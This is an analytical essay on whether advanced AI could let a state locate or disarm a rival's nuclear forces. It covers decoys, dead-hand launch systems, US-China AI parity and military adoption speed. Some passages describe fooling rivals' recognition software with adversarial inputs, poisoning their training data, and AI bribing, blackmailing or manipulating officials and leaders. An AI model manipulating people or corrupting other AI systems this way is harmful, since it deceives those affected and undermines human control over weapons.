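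In principle, submarines also have a low-tech refuge. Fearon passes on a suggestion that if AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarines could not follow. However, the attacker would know which lake to bombard.

### Deception designed with AI

Geist's *Deterrence under Uncertainty* is mainly about deception, which he thinks AI will improve greatly. In a review of the book, Karadeniz (2025) describes "fog-of-war machines", which combine forged images, fake radio traffic, false radar echoes, objects that confuse image-recognition software, and false data fed to the enemy in real time. In the 1983 film *WarGames*, a military computer called WOPR nearly starts a nuclear war. Geist thinks states should aim to build an "Anti-WOPR" to prevent the enemy's computer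 from forming an accurate picture.

AI could help a defender fool the image-recognition software that a rival uses to find its launchers. The defender could train its own software to recognise the launchers, then have another program search for changes in paint or netting that make the software mistake a launcher for a lorry. Horowitz and colleagues note that inputs of this kind can make a neural network give a wrong answer with high confidence, and in 2019 they knew of no full remedy. AI Frontiers still described the problem as very hard in 2026. Winter-Levy suggests that a state could also corrupt the data that a rival's software learns from. For example, if the state expects the rival to observe its missile tests, it could stage them so that the software learns the wrong things about its decoys.

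Some deception at sea needs no AI, such as Winter-Levy's example of playing a recording of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. AI could vary the recording so that it never sounded the same twice, or work out which of a submarine's real noises gave it away. Geist argues more generally that the techniques that might find a hidden submarine are also the best tools for defeating the search. He told NPR, in KBIA's *A new book asks if AI can cause the kinds of nuclear disasters* (2023), that a bigger computer cannot make up for missing knowledge. He also argues that no computer could combine so many sensor readings, but deception could work even if he were wrong about that.

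The defender aims for what Geist calls "engineered multistability", a situation in which every sensor reading fits several contradictory explanations and the attacker can neither confirm nor rule out any of them. The defender only needs to convince the attacker that a strike is too unlikely to succeed to be worth the risk, which does not require the attacker to believe a particular lie.

Deception may be less reliable than Geist hopes. Lin points out that defenders can test their countermeasures, but they can test them only against their own imitation of the enemy. A state can check that its dummies fool its own satellites, but a rival whose better satellites can identify the dummies has every reason not to reveal this. Designing good deception may also require good AI. If only one side had superintelligence, the other could still use netting and random movement, but its AI-designed camouflage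 might be worthless.

The third is that attackers can deceive too. In the same interview, Geist said a nuclear war might be winnable if a president mistook a real attack for a false alarm and failed to retaliate until it was too late. An AI that could convincingly imitate a malfunction would make this mistake more likely. It would be most dangerous to a country that relied on launching on warning, and least dangerous to one with submarines at sea, since they can retaliate days later. Geist thinks it remains difficult to start a war between the United States and Russia by faking an attack, because of how both countries confirm that an attack is under way.

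### Protecting the order to fire

Nuclear weapons are less exposed to hacking than most modern machines because they are old-fashioned. Goldstein and Salib point out that the first bombs contained no computers, and that long-range missiles can work with technology familiar to 1950s engineers. A state that feared superintelligent hackers could, without using any AI, remove electronics from its arsenal or air-gap its systems by physically disconnecting them from outside networks.

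Submarines and trucks still have to receive orders, usually by radio. Fearon suggests protecting these messages with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes, held only by the sender and receiver. If the code is truly random, at least as long as the message, and used only once, even a superintelligence could not decipher the message without it, because every possible message of that length is equally consistent with the signal. An attacker could still steal the tables or jam the signal.

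Air gaps also have weaknesses. Horowitz and colleagues warn that malware can reach a disconnected weapon through the software that ground crews use to maintain it. Fearon also considers whether an AI could bribe, blackmail or manipulate the people inside the system, and admits he is not sure what anyone could do about that.

AI could contribute more to defending the networks that have to stay connected. It could look for flaws before an enemy found them, and Horowitz and colleagues imagine networks that repair themselves after an attack, with long-endurance drones relaying messages if satellites fail. Winter-Levy expects states to use AI this way but says nobody knows whether it will help cyberattackers or cyberdefenders more. A state with weaker AI would therefore be safer disconnecting its systems than keeping them connected and trying to defend them. But it would lose some control, because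 a government that sends fewer messages to its forces has fewer chances to correct a misunderstanding.

### Carriers without crews

A bomber in the air is much harder to destroy than one parked at a base, but its crew gets tired. According to Horowitz and colleagues, crews of the American B-2 bomber have flown missions of up to about 40 hours. Uncrewed aircraft have flown for 80 hours and could stay up for several days if refuelled in flight. A state that always kept some nuclear-armed drones in the air would force an attacker to track and shoot them all down while striking its other targets. The drones would need little more than a good autopilot, and some states might find them cheaper than crewed bombers, although cheap drones would probably be easier to shoot down.

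The drawback is that an uncrewed aircraft has nobody on board to take control if something goes wrong. In 2011 an American RQ-170 stealth drone crashed in Iran, which recovered its technology. A similar loss with a nuclear weapon aboard would be a disaster even if the weapon did not explode. A hacker might take over a drone through its radio link, but without that link the drone could not be recalled. The head of the US Air Force's nuclear bomber command said in 2016 that he wanted people aboard the new B-21 for nuclear missions. A Russian general suggested in 2012 that Russia might have an uncrewed nuclear bomber in the 2040s.

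### Weapons that do not arrive by missile

Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a weapon that came by sea or was already in the country. Russia's Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo that steers itself and is supposed to travel thousands of miles. Vladimir Putin confirmed its existence in 2018 and described it as a response to American missile defence. Fearon cites suggestions that Russia might hide such torpedoes on the seabed in advance. Poseidon may need little AI. One Russian report claimed that it might use AI to evade anti-submarine forces, but the naval analyst H. I. Sutton expects its route planning to be simple. Sutton also doubts that it is especially quiet.

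Horowitz and colleagues think Poseidon adds only a little to Russia's deterrent, because it can reach coastal targets but not inland command centres, missile silos or cities. This is a fair criticism if Russia wants to be able to destroy every kind of American target. It matters less for Fearon's argument, since New York and Los Angeles are on the coast and a threat to them might be enough to deter an attack.

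Poseidon is also so slow that two governments might agree to end a war before it arrived. At its reported maximum of 70 knots, it would take about 41 hours to reach New York from the Denmark Strait and about 57 from the Barents Sea. If Russia could not recall it, it would destroy a city after the ceasefire. A recall signal would be difficult to send, because radio travels badly through seawater, and the ability to receive one would give a hacker a way into the torpedo's controls.

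A state could also hide nuclear weapons inside its rival's territory beforehand. Fearon asks why small nuclear devices could not be smuggled in when huge quantities of drugs are, and notes that Ukraine smuggled the drones for its 2025 attack on Russian airfields deep into Russia. This might be the best answer that a state without AI has to a missile shield, but it would be one of the most dangerous. If the rival found even one device, it would probably treat the planting of it as an act of war. The owner would have to trust a few agents with a weapon that it could not guard openly. And if a device exploded by accident, the victim would have no missile track to show who was responsible or whether more explosions would follow.

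### Retaliation without a live order

An attacker who has cut the links between a government and its forces gains little if the forces can retaliate anyway. The simplest way to ensure they can is to authorize people in advance to retaliate. Lalwani explains that when a British submarine loses touch with its government, its commander follows a procedure to judge whether a nuclear strike has destroyed the country, and opens the prime minister's letter of last resort only if he concludes that it has. An attacker who killed the whole British government would still have to find the submarine, and could not know what the letter said.

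This requires no AI, but the commander must be able to launch without a fresh order, so his judgement is the main protection against a mistake. Goldstein and Salib suggest that the United States might similarly delegate launch authority if it feared that AI-guided drones could assassinate the president, who alone can order a launch. Giving more people that authority reduces what an attacker gains by killing any one of them, but it also raises the chance that somebody launches without good reason.

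The Soviet Perimeter system also left the launch decision to people, according to the former officers whose accounts Horowitz and colleagues use. The leadership would switch it on in a crisis. Sensors for light, radiation, pressure and ground tremors would then monitor Soviet territory for nuclear explosions. If they detected one, the system would check whether it could still communicate with the General Staff. If no order to halt arrived within a set period, between 15 minutes and an hour, authority would pass to duty officers in an underground bunker. They could then launch rockets that would transmit firing codes to the missile silos as they flew over the country. The accounts disagree about how automatic Perimeter was, and some former officials said it never entered service.

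The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret from the United States, which was odd for a deterrent. The former officers said it was meant to reassure Soviet leaders. A leader with an ambiguous warning of attack might feel that he had to launch at once or lose his missiles. If he trusted Perimeter to retaliate after his death, he could wait to see whether the warning was real. On this account, automation made a launch on a false warning less likely. But it also created a new risk that an accidental explosion and a failure of communications during a crisis could leave the decision to launch to a few officers in a bunker.

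Goldstein and Salib go further and imagine "dead hand" systems that would launch automatically unless someone sent them a cryptographic code at regular intervals. Unlike an ordinary weapon, such a system would fire if its communications failed, so a cyberattack on command networks would be self-defeating unless the attacker could destroy every weapon before the next code was due. The mechanism would need only a timer and a way to verify the code, so a state without advanced AI could build it.

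The risk of accident depends heavily on how often the code is due. Suppose a missed code triggers a launch, and each code has a one-in-a-million chance of failing to arrive because of a fault.

| Time between codes | Chance of accidental launch over 30 years | Longest time an attacker would have after cutting the link |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 23% | One hour |
| One day | 1.1% | One day |
| One week | 0.16% | One week |

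A long interval between codes is safer but gives an attacker more time to find the weapons. The designers could require several missed codes in a row before launch. This would guard against random faults, but it would lengthen the delay and would not help if a software error blocked every code. They could switch the system on only in a crisis, as with Perimeter, but it would offer no protection against a surprise attack in peacetime. Anyone who could jam the signal for long enough could start a nuclear war, and an attacker who stole the codes could keep the weapons from launching for as long as it liked.

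A dead hand can deter only if the rival believes in it. Geist told NPR about Schelling's example of a negotiator who throws away his hearing aid so that he can no longer hear the other side's demands, and makes sure the other side knows. Horowitz and colleagues note that automation is harder to show to a rival because it consists of software. A state could let its rival inspect the code, but that would help the rival defeat the system.

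Goldstein and Salib also describe a threat that missile defence could not stop, because no weapons would have to reach the enemy. A weak state could hide a stockpile in a remote place and threaten to explode it there, causing a nuclear winter that would harm everyone. The science is doubtful, because models of nuclear winter get most of their smoke from burning cities, and explosions in a desert might produce too little. The threat would also be hard to believe, since the state's own people would be among the first to suffer. Goldstein and Salib themselves call such strategies extraordinarily dangerous.

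### Who would automate, and what they have promised

Horowitz and colleagues argue that the states most likely to take these risks are those that doubt their ability to retaliate. A country with secure forces, such as the United States, can keep people in charge and wait for better information. A country that fears a disarming strike worries more about missing a real attack than about reacting to a false one. They saw signs of this in China, whose officials feared that their early-warning systems would miss an American attack and were investing in AI to help them respond faster. China has since improved its early-warning satellites, which may have eased that fear. But a rival's progress towards superintelligence could revive it, even if the new AI couldn't actually find Chinese missiles.

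In the years before 1983, the Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to compare Soviet and American strength and to warn if the United States was about to achieve decisive superiority. Intelligence officers tended to supply information that matched their leaders' fears, and the program's results then reinforced those fears. A frightened government may therefore use automation badly, because fear shapes the data and discourages people from questioning the results.

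Several of these measures would be hard to reconcile with promises to keep humans in control. In June 2026, AI Frontiers cited two such commitments as current. Section 1638 of the American defence authorisation act for 2025 calls for a human in the loop in nuclear decisions, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to start a nuclear launch. Congress can amend section 1638, and the Biden-Xi agreement is an understanding between two leaders, one of whom has left office. Russia was not a party to it. Letters of last resort are compatible with both commitments, and so is Perimeter if officers really made the final decision. An automatic launch unless someone cancels it would defeat the purpose of both, although a government could claim that a simple timer is not AI.

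AI Frontiers relies more on politics than on these promises, arguing that no leader would willingly hand over the most important decision of his life. It cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a launch. That makes an automatic launch system unlikely, and it probably also rules out giving submarine commanders much authority. But a country where only one man can order a launch also has the most to gain from being able to retaliate without him.

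## The argument that rivals with similar AI remain vulnerable to each other

Some of the defender's measures, such as AI-designed camouflage, may be worthless against a rival whose AI is much better, but this weakness disappears if the two sides' AI is about equal. A program that helps one navy pick out a submarine from the noise can help the other navy work out which noises to remove, and a program that finds flaws in an enemy's command network can also find flaws in its owner's network. Each improvement in finding weapons then brings an equal improvement in hiding them, so neither side gains a usable advantage and both remain vulnerable to each other.

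Few writers defend in full the argument that rivals with similar AI would remain vulnerable to each other. It is easiest to find among people who fear what would happen if one side had better AI. Pimpale calls the "AI gap between the attacker and retaliator" the root cause of the danger. He expects AI to make interceptors cheaper than the missiles they stop, but only because he assumes that one side has better AI. If both sides had similar AI, and it cut the prices of interceptors and missiles by 90%, an interceptor that had cost ten times as much as a missile would still cost ten times as much.

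*Superintelligence vs the second strike*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a nuclear deterrent mainly gives its owner time to develop a better one, and that "without a comparable AI base, this will not happen fast enough". It imagines the United States acquiring a fully developed intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers. The United States would have been strongly tempted to strike first. In reality, missile technology arrived in small steps, and each side had time to respond to the other's advances.

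Writers who are more confident in deterrence rely less on parity. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that threatened states "don't necessarily need to be at the technological frontier" to protect their forces. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon expects that any AI that greatly improved hacking would also greatly improve defence against it. But he adds that if both sides had such AI, "the net impact is not clear". He is also writing there about conventional forces.

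### Parity in models, computing, industry and data

Two states with equally capable models may still differ in how much computing power they have to run them, what their factories can build and what they know about each other's forces.

Having equally capable AI matters most where one side's software works against the other's. A defender with weaker AI may miss a flaw in its command network that the attacker's AI finds, or build decoys that the attacker's AI recognises as fake. *Superintelligence vs the second strike* applies the same reasoning to persuasion, predicting that superhuman AI will be very effective at manipulating a leader who has no AI help, but much less effective against one with trustworthy AI advisers.

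Computing power determines how many copies of a model can work at once. An attacker needs a lot of it to watch the oceans and a continent's roads continuously. The defender already knows where its launchers are, so it probably needs much less. Searching for software flaws is an exception, because a side with more computing power can find more flaws, and the attacker may need only one that the defender missed.

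A defender with excellent AI models but poor factories would know which decoys, submarines and satellites to build but be unable to build them, although dummy trucks are much easier to manufacture than a network of satellites. Fearon suggests that the most important military effects of AGI may come from using it to make a country's defence industry radically more efficient.

Military data includes recordings of submarines and radar images of missile trucks. An attacker has to collect this data from a secretive enemy, whereas a defender can record its own submarines whenever it likes and does not need equally good data on the enemy's forces.

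The parity argument therefore depends most on rivals having similar models and enough industry to build what those models design. It can hold despite larger gaps in computing power and data.

### How far China is behind

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many AI tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this measure, it finds that every frontier model since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported a smaller gap for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Since January the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, slightly more than Epoch AI had measured the previous October (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The leading open models are mostly Chinese, so this gap is a rough guide to China's public progress, but a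 Chinese company or the army could have a better model that it hasn't released.

A short lag can mean a large difference in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), a tracker by the programmer yaroslavvb, shows the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scoring 51, the same as an American model released 3.4 months earlier. By the time GLM-5.2 was released, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 60. Epoch's four-month lag corresponds to eight points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

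The estimated gap also depends on the test. Blockport's *China Narrows AI Lead Over U.S. to 39 Arena Points*, reporting on Stanford University's AI Index, puts the best American model 2.7 per cent ahead on Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers. The percentage means little because Arena's scale has no natural zero. A lead of 39 points means that users would prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time. Another LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, finds that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large as public tests suggest, which would turn Epoch's estimate of four months into nearly eight. The newsletter Interconnects objects that Epoch and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both use simple test set-ups, without the coding tools that developers train their models to use.

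Some of these tests involve cyberattack, which a state might use against a rival's command network, but none involves hunting submarines. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models five attempts at each of 70 short cyber tasks and also had them attack simulated networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports that GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as the best models released four months before it. On a simulated corporate network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. In 2025, AISI had found open models six to ten months behind the frontier.

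AISI warns that these results do not support inferences about other capabilities or predict whether open models will match the large jumps in cyber skill that two American models made in April 2026. The simulated networks also had no active defenders, whereas a nuclear command network would have them. Later results look worse for China. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, AISI and CAISI tested a newer Chinese model on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser and found it far behind the leading American models, though ahead of GLM-5.2. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that the best open model, by then GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

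Computing power shows a wider gap. Epoch estimates how many arithmetic operations went into training some of the models on its index.

| Model | Country | Released | Training operations | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | United States | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 | United States | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| Qwen3-Max | China | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 145 |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

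Epoch marks all of these estimates as speculative except the one for Kimi K2.5, and it gives none for GPT-5.5 or K2.5's successor, K2.6. If the figures are roughly right, Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 six months later with about one-ninetieth of the computing power. A country can therefore be far behind in computing power but only months behind in models. Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, may be part of the explanation. The Decoder suggests that it may also explain Kimi K3's weakness on the Chrome flaws. If distillation is part of the explanation, China's near-parity depends partly on American companies letting outsiders use their best models, and a government that hoped to disarm a rival would probably end that access.

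The Next Web (2026), also reporting on Stanford's index, puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. This excludes state spending, which matters more in China. The article adds that China invests far more in energy and manufacturing, and Blockport reports 295,000 industrial robot installations in China against 34,200 in the United States. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that China's open models reinforce this industrial strength. China would be well placed in a contest decided by how many decoys and missile trucks each side could build.

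### When a lag of months is dangerous

How much a seven-month lag matters depends on how quickly states can turn new AI into attacks and countermeasures. Suppose a state needs *a* months to turn a new generation of AI into a working attack. Its rival gets equally good AI *L* months later and then needs *c* months to field a countermeasure. The attacker has a window of *L* + *c* − *a* months, or no window if the result is negative. In this invented example, progress speeds up tenfold but the lag stays the same.

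| | Lag (*L*) | Time to build the attack (*a*) | Time to counter it (*c*) | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 7 months | 36 months | 24 months | None |
| Fast takeoff | 7 months | 3.6 months | 2.4 months | 5.8 months |

When progress is slow, the countermeasure is ready five months before the attack, and it would still be ready in time if the rival lagged by a year. In the fast takeoff, the attacker has almost six months before the rival has a countermeasure. A faster takeoff shortens the other times but not the lag, because the rival still starts its own acceleration seven months after the leader. If the whole takeoff lasted three months, the leader's would end four months before the rival's began.

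During a takeoff, the lag could shorten if the rival stole the leader's model, or lengthen if the rival could no longer distill it. The example also assumes that the rival does nothing until it has equal AI, though it could hang netting and move its trucks at random straight away. Finally, the example assumes that factories and armed forces could work ten times faster, which Fearon and Winter-Levy would doubt.

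### Russia

Russia is a difficult case for the parity argument. It has more usable warheads than any other country, but no Russian model has ever led Epoch's index, and Winter-Levy says the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's. If deterrence required similar AI, Russia's deterrent would weaken as American AI improved.

A large arsenal helps, but extra targets cannot easily make up for a more accurate attacker. Suppose Russia wants to keep the chance that a strike destroys every target below 10 per cent, and the attacker's failures are independent. If the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each target, Russia needs about 230 targets. At 99.9 per cent it needs about 2,300, and at 99.99 per cent about 23,000. Each time the attacker cuts its failure rate by 90 per cent, Russia needs ten times as many launchers or convincing decoys, and it has a much smaller economy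 than the attacker to pay for them.

Russia is better protected by measures that do not depend on parity. Its submarines can stay close to home, where, as Winter-Levy points out, it can guard them with its own underwater sensors. It also has Poseidon and may still have Perimeter. Russia could try to make up for weak AI by using the AI it has to speed up its nuclear decisions, but this might make matters worse. In *Waltzing into uncertainty*, Zatsepina (2026) uses the case of Russia to argue that AI disrupts the logic of deterrence by bringing speed, opacity and algorithmic bias into decisions that are supposed to be cautious.

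If Russia's deterrent survives a long period of clear American superiority in AI, that will show that parity was unnecessary and that hiding and dispersing its weapons kept the deterrent intact. No such evidence exists yet, because no state has AI powerful enough to test the claim. If AI progresses slowly, Russia would probably be safe for many years. In a fast takeoff, its large arsenal would be less reassuring, especially against an attack on the command network that all its weapons share.

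### Britain, France, Pakistan and North Korea

A state needs AI comparable to that of its likely attacker, which may not be the world leader in AI. Britain and France are allies of the United States, and the nuclear power they worry about most is Russia, which has no frontier AI either. Britain also has ties to frontier AI beyond its own companies. Google DeepMind, which Epoch counts as American, has its headquarters in London, and AISI tests leading models. France has its own AI company, Mistral, but it is not at the frontier.

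Their forces are small, however. Britain can launch nuclear weapons only from submarines, and usually only one of its four boats is on patrol. Because the boats in port are easy targets, an attacker with a 90 per cent chance of tracking and sinking the one at sea would have close to a 90 per cent chance of disarming Britain. Such an attack would not need 300 things to go right. France also has nuclear-armed aircraft, but it too depends heavily on very few submarines at sea. If Russia or China acquired AI that could find submarines, Britain and France would have more reason to worry than the United States.

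Pakistan's weapons are meant to deter India. Neither country has built a frontier model, so the balance between them may depend on who supplies their AI. If India bought American AI and Pakistan used Chinese models, India and Pakistan would have the same gap in AI as the United States and China. India's much larger economy would also help it build satellites and interceptors.

North Korea has no kind of parity with its main adversaries. Winter-Levy estimates that the United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over it. North Korea's small arsenal has still deterred them, but they have not had superintelligence. It has few warheads and little room to hide them, so it would probably be the first nuclear state that a leader in AI could hope to disarm.

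### Models they did not build

Countries that cannot build frontier AI may be able to buy, download or steal it. Downloading is the easiest. AISI notes that the owner of an open model can run it privately, without sending data back to the developer, and that nobody can withdraw it afterwards. Running one is also cheap enough for even North Korea to afford. AISI puts the cost of one long run on its simulated networks at about $85 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model got less far.

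An open model would be months behind the leading models, which is tolerable if progress is slow. Trust may be the bigger problem, because a state that used a foreign model to check its command network would have to trust that the developer had not trained it to overlook certain flaws. Pakistan might accept that risk from a Chinese company, but the Chinese government could stop open releases if it came to see AI as decisive for its own security.

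Renting a closed model over the internet would give a state better AI, but would also let a foreign company see its questions and cut it off in a crisis. There may also not be enough computing power to rent. Epoch AI finds that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. A state that stole the best model would not depend on the company, but it would still need the hardware to run it, and in a fast takeoff it would have to steal the next model a few weeks later.

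All three methods provide only models. A small state would still have to record its own submarines and build decoys in its own factories. An open model is probably good enough for checking networks and designing camouflage while AI progress is slow, but it would not protect a state from a leader that had pulled years ahead in a few months.

### Equal AI that favours the attacker

Even equality would not make deterrence secure if the technology favoured whoever struck first. Suppose two states each have 100 missile silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be sure of destroying one. If each missile carries a single warhead, an attack on all the rival's silos takes 200 missiles, twice as many as the attacker has. If each missile carries ten warheads, the attack takes 20 missiles and leaves 80 in reserve. The two states are equal in both cases, but in the second, whichever strikes first can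 disarm the other. American and Soviet planners faced a version of this problem when they put several warheads on each missile, and submarines did much to stop it getting worse.

AI could have a similar effect if it helped searchers more than hiders. Two states with equally good sensors would each know where the other's launchers were, and in a crisis each would fear an imminent attack on its own. Parity would then add to the danger, because both governments, rather than only one, would have a reason to strike first.

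Cybersecurity already provides an example. Firefox's developers publish the code that fixes a flaw before users receive the update. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 used these fixes to work out attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. The developers can use the same model, but it does not make millions of users install an update any sooner. A military network that was slow to install fixes would have the same weakness, although an air gap would make it harder to reach.

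AI may also lower costs unevenly. If it made interceptors 20 times cheaper and missiles only twice as cheap, an interceptor that once cost ten times as much as a missile would then cost the same as one, even though both sides had identical AI.

*Nuclear fallacy*, published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, gives a different reason to doubt that equality would bring calm. It treats the AGI race as winner-takes-all and argues that each side would consider losing worse than the danger of nuclear war. On that view, two evenly matched rivals would race harder because either could still win. But like Tan's model, this argument assumes that the winner would gain total dominance, so it cannot show that deterrence would fail.

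Equally capable AI would also help the United States more than China as long as China has the smaller arsenal. *Superintelligence vs the second strike* points out that an attacker who knows only roughly where a submarine is must use many warheads to cover a large area of ocean, and that China, with about 600 in all, would soon run out. The same sensors would be more useful to the United States, which has six times as many warheads. Until China built more weapons, it would need to be better at hiding its forces than the United States.

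## The argument that armed forces adopt AI too slowly for a sudden disarming strike

In the fast-takeoff example, an attacker with a seven-month lead in AI gained a window of almost six months, but only because its factories and armed forces worked ten times faster than before. Some writers expect AI research to speed up that much but doubt that armed forces would. If they are right, an AI could work out how to find every Chinese missile truck long before the American armed forces could use the method, and China could respond in the meantime.

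### From a design to a usable force

If an AI designed a small underwater drone that could follow a missile submarine, engineers would first have to build a prototype, and AI would probably help most at this stage. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, written at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Los Alamos, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) estimate that a team of mathematicians might spend a million dollars developing one long-shot idea for breaking a code, while AI agents could generate and test a thousand such ideas in minutes for a few hundred dollars. They think this method suits any problem whose answers are easy to check, and they give finding undersea vehicles as an example. That example is doubtful, because a computer can check whether an algorithm factors a number, but somebody has to test a method for finding submarines on a real submarine, or at least on good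 recordings of one.

Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of underwater drones, and that most of these have low endurance and cannot communicate secretly over long distances. AI could design a drone factory and perhaps run it, but somebody would still have to build it and supply it with batteries and sonar parts. Sea trials also take time, because the most direct way to prove that a drone can stay out for six months is to keep it at sea that long.

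Linking the drones to satellites, command posts and missiles is largely software work, so AI could do much of it. Officers would have to decide who may order an attack on a submarine and how the navy and the missile forces would time their strikes. An AI could draft these rules in an afternoon, but the services would still have to agree to them. Crews would have to practise, though with automation fewer people would need to. Politicians would have to fund the system, and a president would have to decide to use it.

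The steps that AI cannot shorten limit how fast the whole process can go. In the earlier example, the attack took 36 months to build when progress was slow. If 12 of those months were design and software work, and AI made that work ten times faster, the attack would still take about 25 months to build. Making that work instantaneous would save only about one more month. The total could fall to the 3.6 months in the fast-takeoff example only if production, trials and decisions also became much faster.

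### Why institutions may be slower than technology

In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon imagines that AGI has a brilliant idea for making drone swarms work. Building the drones would still take factories, production processes and "a thousand tiny policy decisions", and turning them into an operational force would take thousands more. At each step, the people and departments involved have different goals and information. Fearon thinks this limits AGI as firmly as physics does. He cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that no method of combining individual preferences into a group choice can satisfy a few modest conditions all at once.

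Arrow's theorem is a minor obstacle for an army, because a commander can settle a disagreement by giving an order. Private information is a bigger problem, since a general who overrules his engineers may never learn what they knew.

Winter-Levy expects testing, doctrine and bureaucracy to lag behind the technology even if a breakthrough happens overnight. Governments would be especially careful with a disarming strike, because a mistake in preparing it could provoke the rival into attacking first. But he calls the length of the delay "unknowable" and expects it to vary greatly between states and leaders, which leaves open whether it would be longer than the attacker's lead.

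The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a more general account of why technology spreads slowly in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish invention (developing new AI methods), innovation (turning those methods into products), adoption (an individual's or organisation's decision to use a product) and diffusion (the wider process by which use spreads). Each stage has its own speed limits. Electricity had little effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned their factories around production lines. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could not let them learn by crashing.

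Their medical example is closer to a disarming strike. The company Epic sold hospitals a program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. A program that hunts missile trucks could fail in a similar way. If analysts trained it on trucks they had already found, it might learn to recognise only those that are easy to find.

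Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, but they exclude military AI, which they say involves classified capabilities and "unique dynamics". Using their theory to rule out a sudden disarming strike therefore means applying it to a case they excluded. In a 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they acknowledge that an attacker can cause harm without going through slow organisational adoption. They are discussing AI misuse in general, but the point could also apply to a small team of government hackers.

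The political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025) argues in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* that factory output would limit an army even after it had adopted AGI. Weisiger expects no system to survive for long in a war between advanced armies, partly because each side concentrates on destroying whatever gives the other an advantage. A state with AGI could therefore use drones only as fast as it could replace them. This would be a serious constraint in a long conventional war, but it would matter less in a disarming strike, which would be over within hours.

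Weisiger's other argument is more relevant to a short attack. Today's AI combines impressive abilities with basic failures, so he thinks a military AGI could well have blind spots when first deployed. An attacker who struck as soon as the system was ready would be using it when it was least reliable, but waiting to find and fix the blind spots would give the rival more time.

### How long earlier weapons took

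| Weapon | Starting point | First usable force | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris missile submarine | Separate navy programme, December 1956 | First patrol, November 1960 | 4 years |
| Laser-guided bomb | First working laser, 1960 | Combat trials in Vietnam, 1968 | 8 years |
| F-117 stealth aircraft | First design studies, 1974 | Operational squadron, 1983 | 9 years |
| Columbia-class missile submarine | Start of construction, 2020 | Planned completion, 2031 | 11 years |

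The starting points differ. Design work on the Columbia class began years before construction, so 11 years understates how long the program has taken. Generous and colleagues, who give the Columbia dates, add that even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade.

Polaris was fast partly because the Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957 frightened the US government into bringing the navy's target date forward by about three years. A single office managed the whole programme and accepted a first missile with a shorter range than planned. To save time, shipbuilders took an attack submarine already under construction, cut it in two and inserted a section holding 16 missiles. The developers of the F-117 similarly borrowed engines and flight controls from existing aircraft, and engineers built laser guidance as a kit for ordinary bombs. In all three cases, the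 armed forces saved time by adding a new capability to something they already had.

Guided weapons took much longer to become common. They made up less than a tenth of the weapons American forces dropped in the 1991 Gulf War, and about two-thirds in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But for a disarming strike, the attacker would need AI only where people find targets, plan the attack and control the weapons. Polaris's four years are therefore a better guide than the 43 years between the first laser and the invasion of Iraq, though even four years would be a very long time in a fast takeoff.

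### How quickly armed forces are adopting AI

Armies may also be quicker than companies to adopt AI. Scott Sullivan, a law professor at the US Military Academy at West Point, replies directly to Narayanan and Kapoor in *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology* (2026). He argues that armies escape many of the pressures that make companies cautious. Patients can sue a hospital that relies on a bad program, and a company that buys one loses its own money. When a military system fails, taxpayers and civilians bear most of the consequences, and secrecy may hide the failure. Armies also fear that an enemy will adopt the technology first.

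In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, instead of choosing one supplier. According to Sullivan, the Pentagon has since given millions of personnel access to frontier AI tools. Its AI Acceleration Strategy treats adopting AI too slowly as a bigger danger than using imperfectly aligned AI. The strategy also orders a review of funding for exercises that do not make meaningful use of AI.

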